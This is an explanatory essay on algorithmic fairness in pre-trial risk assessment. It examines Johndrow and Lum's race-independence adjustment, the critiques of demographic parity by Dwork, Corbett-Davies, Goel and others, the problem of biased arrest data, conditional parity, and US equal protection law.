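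The choice of cut-off also matters. Bao and colleagues cite research in which the predicted chance of re-arrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10 to 42 percent across different tools. Johndrow and Lum's cut-off of 50 percent is higher than all of these, and they acknowledge that the number of people whose label changes could differ at other cut-offs. A label also doesn't determine what happens to a defendant, because judges usually have the final say and many ignore the recommendations of risk tools. The Broward test only examined labels, so it cannot show whether fewer Black defendants would go to jail.

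Later researchers have become more cautious about the data. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits the file with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but warns that a model's true fairness and accuracy may differ significantly from those measured on biased data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) still reports results on the file, but only as a technical comparison with an earlier method, and cautions that there is no reliable ground truth.

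Even the small loss of accuracy is hard to interpret without data on who actually re-offended. Johndrow and Lum say that measuring performance against re-arrest is "not especially well motivated". If police re-arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a model could become better at predicting re-offending while becoming worse at predicting re-arrest. A simulation could test this by generating both true offences and biased arrests, training the model on the arrests, and comparing its predictions with the offences. Johndrow and Lum could not make this comparison because their simulations had only one outcome.

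## Is independence from race the right goal, and may a tool use race to reach it?

Lum and Johndrow's 2016 paper does not discuss objections to demographic parity, but the 2019 article answers several. These objections are to demographic parity in general rather than to the method, and one of the best known predates the method by five years.

### Parity with bad predictions

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples of treatment that satisfies parity but is blatantly unfair. In the first, the most talented members of a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who knows only the majority's habits and recruits from finance may hire equal shares of both groups, but will choose the less talented minority candidates. In the second, an employer deliberately picks unqualified minority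 candidates so that their failure seems to justify later discrimination. In the third, an advertiser reaches both groups equally often, but targets minority members who want the product and majority members who don't.

Johndrow and Lum call this criticism reasonable but doubt that it applies to their case. In their setting, the first example would mean that full-time work was associated with more re-arrests among white defendants and fewer among Black defendants. They think such a reversal is unlikely because risk tools use well-established risk factors, and they note that checking accuracy separately by race would reveal it.

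The check would find the problem, but the developers could not fix it. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a job, and group A makes up three quarters of the data. In group A, the re-arrest rate is 60 percent for people with jobs and 20 percent for people without. In group B, the rates are reversed. The adjustment changes nothing because having a job is already independent of group. A model trained on these data predicts 50 percent for anyone with a job and 30 percent for anyone without. The average prediction in each group is 40 percent, which matches the true rate, but the model rates people with jobs in group B as higher risk than those without, when they are lower risk. A better model would have to treat the groups differently, which the adjusted data are designed to prevent. The Broward results show no sign of this problem, since overall accuracy was similar across races.

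Johndrow and Lum reply that the other two examples both require modellers acting in bad faith. Such modellers could not single out a group, they argue, because they would never see anyone's race. This deals with deliberate sabotage, but Dwork and colleagues also mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit and take less care to find the best ones, which requires only carelessness. Parity between races also doesn't guarantee parity between, say, Black women and white women. An analyst can protect race and sex together, but has to decide in advance which combinations matter.

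Dwork and colleagues prefer a different standard, under which similar people receive similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how much two people differ for the purpose at hand, M(x) and M(y) are their chances of each outcome, and D measures how far apart those chances are. If two groups differ greatly on d, this standard does not produce parity, and imposing parity amounts to preferential treatment. In such cases, they suggest keeping the standard within each group and relaxing it between groups. One version would treat the strongest members of each group as similar, on the view that the original measure misses potential that people lacked the resources to develop.

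Johndrow and Lum's matching of quantiles follows the same idea, but they justify it by pointing to errors in the records rather than to undeveloped potential. Dwork and colleagues' work therefore also offers an argument for the method, even though they argue against its goal.

### Do all groups carry equal risk?

If one group does re-offend more often, equal predictions will be wrong for at least one group. Chouldechova rejected demographic parity for recidivism models, though she thought it might suit hiring or college admissions. Johndrow and Lum reply that her analysis relies on re-arrest being a suitable measure of re-offending, and that she warned of misleading results if re-arrest is biased.

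Aliverti and colleagues, who include Lum and Johndrow, acknowledge a stronger form of the objection. People of colour are more likely to live in conditions that lead to crime, such as poverty. Race-independent predictions may therefore be too low for them, even after allowing for biased arrests.

The main reply is that nobody knows how much of the gap in re-arrests comes from policing and how much from behaviour. In the 2017 preprint, Johndrow and Lum call equal risk a "null hypothesis" that one should return to when there is no adequate evidence of a difference.

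This uncertainty does not show that risk is equal across groups, because if the cause of a gap is unknown, policing may explain all of it, part of it or none. Assuming by default that policing explains all of it means choosing which mistake to risk, and that choice needs a moral or practical defence.

The assumption also has to cover the whole distribution of risk, because parity requires equal distributions, not just equal averages. Johndrow and Lum write in one place that the average level of criminality is independent of race, and in another that the distribution of risk is. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that two groups can have the same average risk but a different spread. If everyone in one group has a 40 percent risk, while half of another group has 20 percent and half has 60, the averages match, but a cut-off of 50 percent flags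 nobody in the first group and half of the second.

A pre-trial tool scores only people whom the police have arrested. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are identical: in each, 100 people have a 60 percent chance of offending in the next two years and 900 have a 10 percent chance. Police arrest half of the high-risk people in both groups, but they arrest 20 percent of the low-risk people in one group and 10 percent in the other. The average risk among those arrested is then 21 percent in the heavily policed group and 28 percent in the other. A tool that scored the two groups of defendants as equally risky would therefore overstate the danger from the heavily policed group, even though the two populations are identical.

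The assumption is also more plausible for some offences than for others. Outside estimates support it for drug use. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research on violent crime in which the racial make-up of people arrested matches both victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. One study found that white offenders were somewhat more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault. In Broward County, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard biased outcome data as perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field, and note that practitioners often respond by predicting only violent arrests. Johndrow and Lum's outcome included any new arrest, so it mixed offences for which equal risk is plausible with others for which it is doubtful.

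The arrest data cannot settle the matter. Suppose that a score S is independent of race and that people with the same score have the same re-arrest rate whatever their race. Then

P(Y = 1 | z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | s) P(s)

The right-hand side does not contain z, so the groups must have equal re-arrest rates overall. When the overall rates differ, a tool that satisfies parity has to give the same score to groups with different re-arrest rates. This is why the adjustment widened the racial gap in re-arrests among people labelled high risk in Broward County. Such a gap reflects biased policing if true risk is equal, and errors in the tool if it is not.

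Aliverti and colleagues offer another defence that does not depend on equal risk. They argue that even with a reliable measure of crime, one might want race-independent predictions to avoid widening existing racial disparities in imprisonment. Parity defended this way is a policy to be judged by its effects.

### Biased arrests within a racial group

Parity between races does not remove bias within a race. In the 2017 preprint, Johndrow and Lum say that their approach implicitly treats re-arrest as an unbiased measure of re-offending among people of the same race, and that this "may not be true".

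The invented town, where police patrol the north more heavily, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the method adjusts district for race, using the town's overall half-and-half split as the target. Averaged over many adjusted datasets, the predicted risk of a drug arrest is as follows:

| Residents | North | South | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

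The races now have equal averages, but within each race the model still rates people in the north as riskier because more police patrol their streets. Johndrow and Lum answer that analysts can protect as many variables as they need. Here, protecting district as well as race would leave the model with nothing to predict from. In general, an analyst would have to know which characteristics attract police attention, and protecting each one would remove some predictive information.

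### Who pays for parity?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that parity can hurt the groups it is supposed to help. Their list of methods for achieving parity includes Feldman and colleagues' repair but not Johndrow and Lum's method, so they are criticizing the goal in general.

They begin with the decision to detain. If preventing a crime is worth b and detaining someone costs c, then detaining a person with risk r is worthwhile when r × b is at least c, or

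r ≥ c / b

If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cut-off is a 25 percent risk for everyone. In their Broward estimates, equal detention rates would require cut-offs of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 16 percent for white defendants. (They print these two figures the other way round, but that would widen the gap in detention and contradict their own discussion, which says white defendants face the stricter rule.) White defendants with a 20 percent risk would then go to jail, although detaining them does more harm than it prevents, while Black defendants with a 28 percent risk would go free. If most violent crime happens within communities, Black communities would bear the harm from those releases.

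This argument assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, which Johndrow and Lum dispute. If biased arrests inflate the estimates for Black defendants, the single cut-off of 25 percent is too strict for them. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that different cut-offs may be right if detention does more social harm in one group than in another.

Another complaint is that parity often makes one group worse off without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) shows this on Adult, a standard test dataset, where the advantaged group's selection rate keeps falling as the parity requirement tightens. Similarly, in Broward County, the share labelled high risk became equal across groups mainly because it rose for white and Hispanic defendants.

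But that result depended on keeping the cut-off at 50 percent. Johndrow and Lum's adjusted predictions have nearly the same distribution in every group, so parity holds at any cut-off. A county could raise the cut-off until about 25 percent of each group counted as high risk. That share would be almost half what it was for Black defendants and about the same as before for white defendants. However, the tool would miss more of the people who go on to be re-arrested.

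*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a different kind of harm, in lending. It discusses a model in which fairness constraints push a bank to lend to members of a disadvantaged group who are likely to default, which lowers the group's average credit score. This harm does not carry over directly to pre-trial release. A loan can hurt the borrower, but a defendant is nearly always better off free, whatever he or she does next. Any harm from a mistaken release falls mostly on other people.

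In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues generalise the argument about harm by showing that formal fairness rules typically lead to policies that are worse than some available alternative, however one reasonably weighs the goals. In their college admissions example, following several popular definitions produces a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have admitted. They conclude that policymakers should compare consequences directly instead of imposing a definition. This is harder for recidivism than for admissions, because nobody can observe actual re-offending, one of the main consequences.

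### Parity among people of the same age

Some critics would accept a racial gap in predictions if it came from a legitimate difference, such as age. Mitchell and colleagues define *conditional demographic parity* as independence from the protected variable among people who are alike in specified respects. If age is the only permitted difference, the requirement is

Ŷ ⊥ Z | age

Johndrow and Lum suggest adjusting prior arrests but leaving age alone. If the analyst keeps each person's real age and adjusts every other covariate conditional on race, real age and the covariates already adjusted, the adjusted covariates are jointly independent of race and age, by the same product formula as before. People of the same age then have the same distribution of predictions whatever their race. Adjusting prior arrests for race alone would not guarantee this, because the link between age and arrests may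 differ by race.

Conditional parity, the milder option, also replaces the assumption of equal risk with a weaker one. Suppose everyone under 25 has a 50 percent risk and everyone older has a 30 percent risk, regardless of race. If half of one racial group and a quarter of another are under 25, their average risks are 40 and 35 percent. Conditional parity would preserve this difference, which full parity would erase.

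The difficulty is deciding which differences to permit. Johndrow and Lum would leave a covariate unadjusted if the analyst is sure it was measured fairly. But even if age is recorded accurately, its link to re-arrest may be unfair, since police may stop young people more often for the same behaviour. Each permitted difference also brings the model closer to the one the method was meant to replace. If every covariate is permitted, conditional parity requires only that the model ignore race, which is fairness through unawareness.

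### Using race to remove its influence

Because the adjustment depends on race, two people with identical records can receive different predictions. In the invented town, a Black resident of the north has a predicted risk of 2.1 percent, while a white neighbour has a predicted risk of 2.4 percent.

Any efficient way of reaching parity uses race. According to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), researchers have proved that the best decision rule under parity applies a different cut-off for each group to the most accurate predictions available. Mitchell and colleagues report that Zachary Lipton and co-authors concluded that systems that use race to build a model, but not to apply it, can never do better than systems that use race openly, and may do worse. Johndrow and Lum's method is a compromise by this standard, because it uses race when scoring people but its model cannot learn different relationships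 for different groups. An agency that wanted only equal detention rates could lose less accuracy by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

Treating identical records differently can be justified if they are evidence of different behaviour. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a Black and a white defendant who have sold drugs equally often. The Black defendant will probably have more drug arrests, so a model that ignores race will rate him as the greater risk. If the outcome is measured accurately, a model that includes race can learn to give his arrests less weight. Johndrow and Lum's adjustment discounts them even if the outcome is measured inaccurately, but it also removes any racial difference in arrests that reflects behaviour.

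In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the state's use of separate risk tools for men and women because it made predictions more accurate. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 were re-arrested about as often as men with a score of 5, so a tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk. But the *Loomis* court was deciding a question of due process, not equal protection, and its reasoning would be hard to extend to an adjustment expected to make predictions of re-arrest slightly less accurate.

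The legal barrier to using race is higher. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's account, the equal protection clause of the US Constitution prohibits government bodies from acting with a discriminatory purpose, and courts treat any explicit use of race as suspect. A government body can defend such a use by showing that it serves a compelling interest. In 2018 they cited certain affirmative action programmes in college admissions as a permitted example. In 2023, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, though colleges may still consider an applicant's own account of how race has affected their life. The decision was not about risk assessment, but a county that changed defendants' records according to their race would be explicitly classifying them by race, and would have to defend this after the Court had rejected the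 practice in admissions.

The law on *disparate impact*, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group regardless of intent, offers the method limited support. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The disparity would have been lawful if the work had required a diploma, so the doctrine is closer to conditional parity than to full parity. It also comes mainly from statutes on particular areas such as employment and housing, not from the Constitution. A county might therefore find the adjustment harder to defend in court than the racial gap it removes.

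Corbett-Davies and Goel do not discuss Johndrow and Lum's method, so applying their account to it is an inference. Johndrow and Lum write that what counts as legally or ethically fair "clearly lies outside our area of expertise".

### Lum's later survey of the assumptions

The survey that Lum wrote with Mitchell and colleagues sets out what someone would have to believe to choose each definition of fairness, without recommending any of them. It gives several possible reasons for choosing parity. One decision, such as release, may always be better for the person concerned. The outcome may be unobserved or badly measured. Someone may believe that the groups are actually alike and that measurement error accounts for the whole difference between them, or may accept that the difference is real and still consider it unjust.

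The last two reasons correspond to two meanings of "biased data". *Statistical bias* is a mismatch between the data and the world, as when arrests misrepresent offending. *Societal bias* is injustice in the world that accurate data would record. A perfect measure of crime would remove the statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect social conditions and decisions about what counts as a crime. Johndrow and Lum's case for parity rests on statistical bias, so better data could overturn it, but Aliverti and colleagues' concern about imprisonment would remain.

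Mitchell and colleagues also question the assumption, made in most of this research, that courts must choose between release and detention. Courts could text defendants reminders of their hearings, or help to pay for transport and childcare. Equal detention rates across races would not establish whether detention was an acceptable option.
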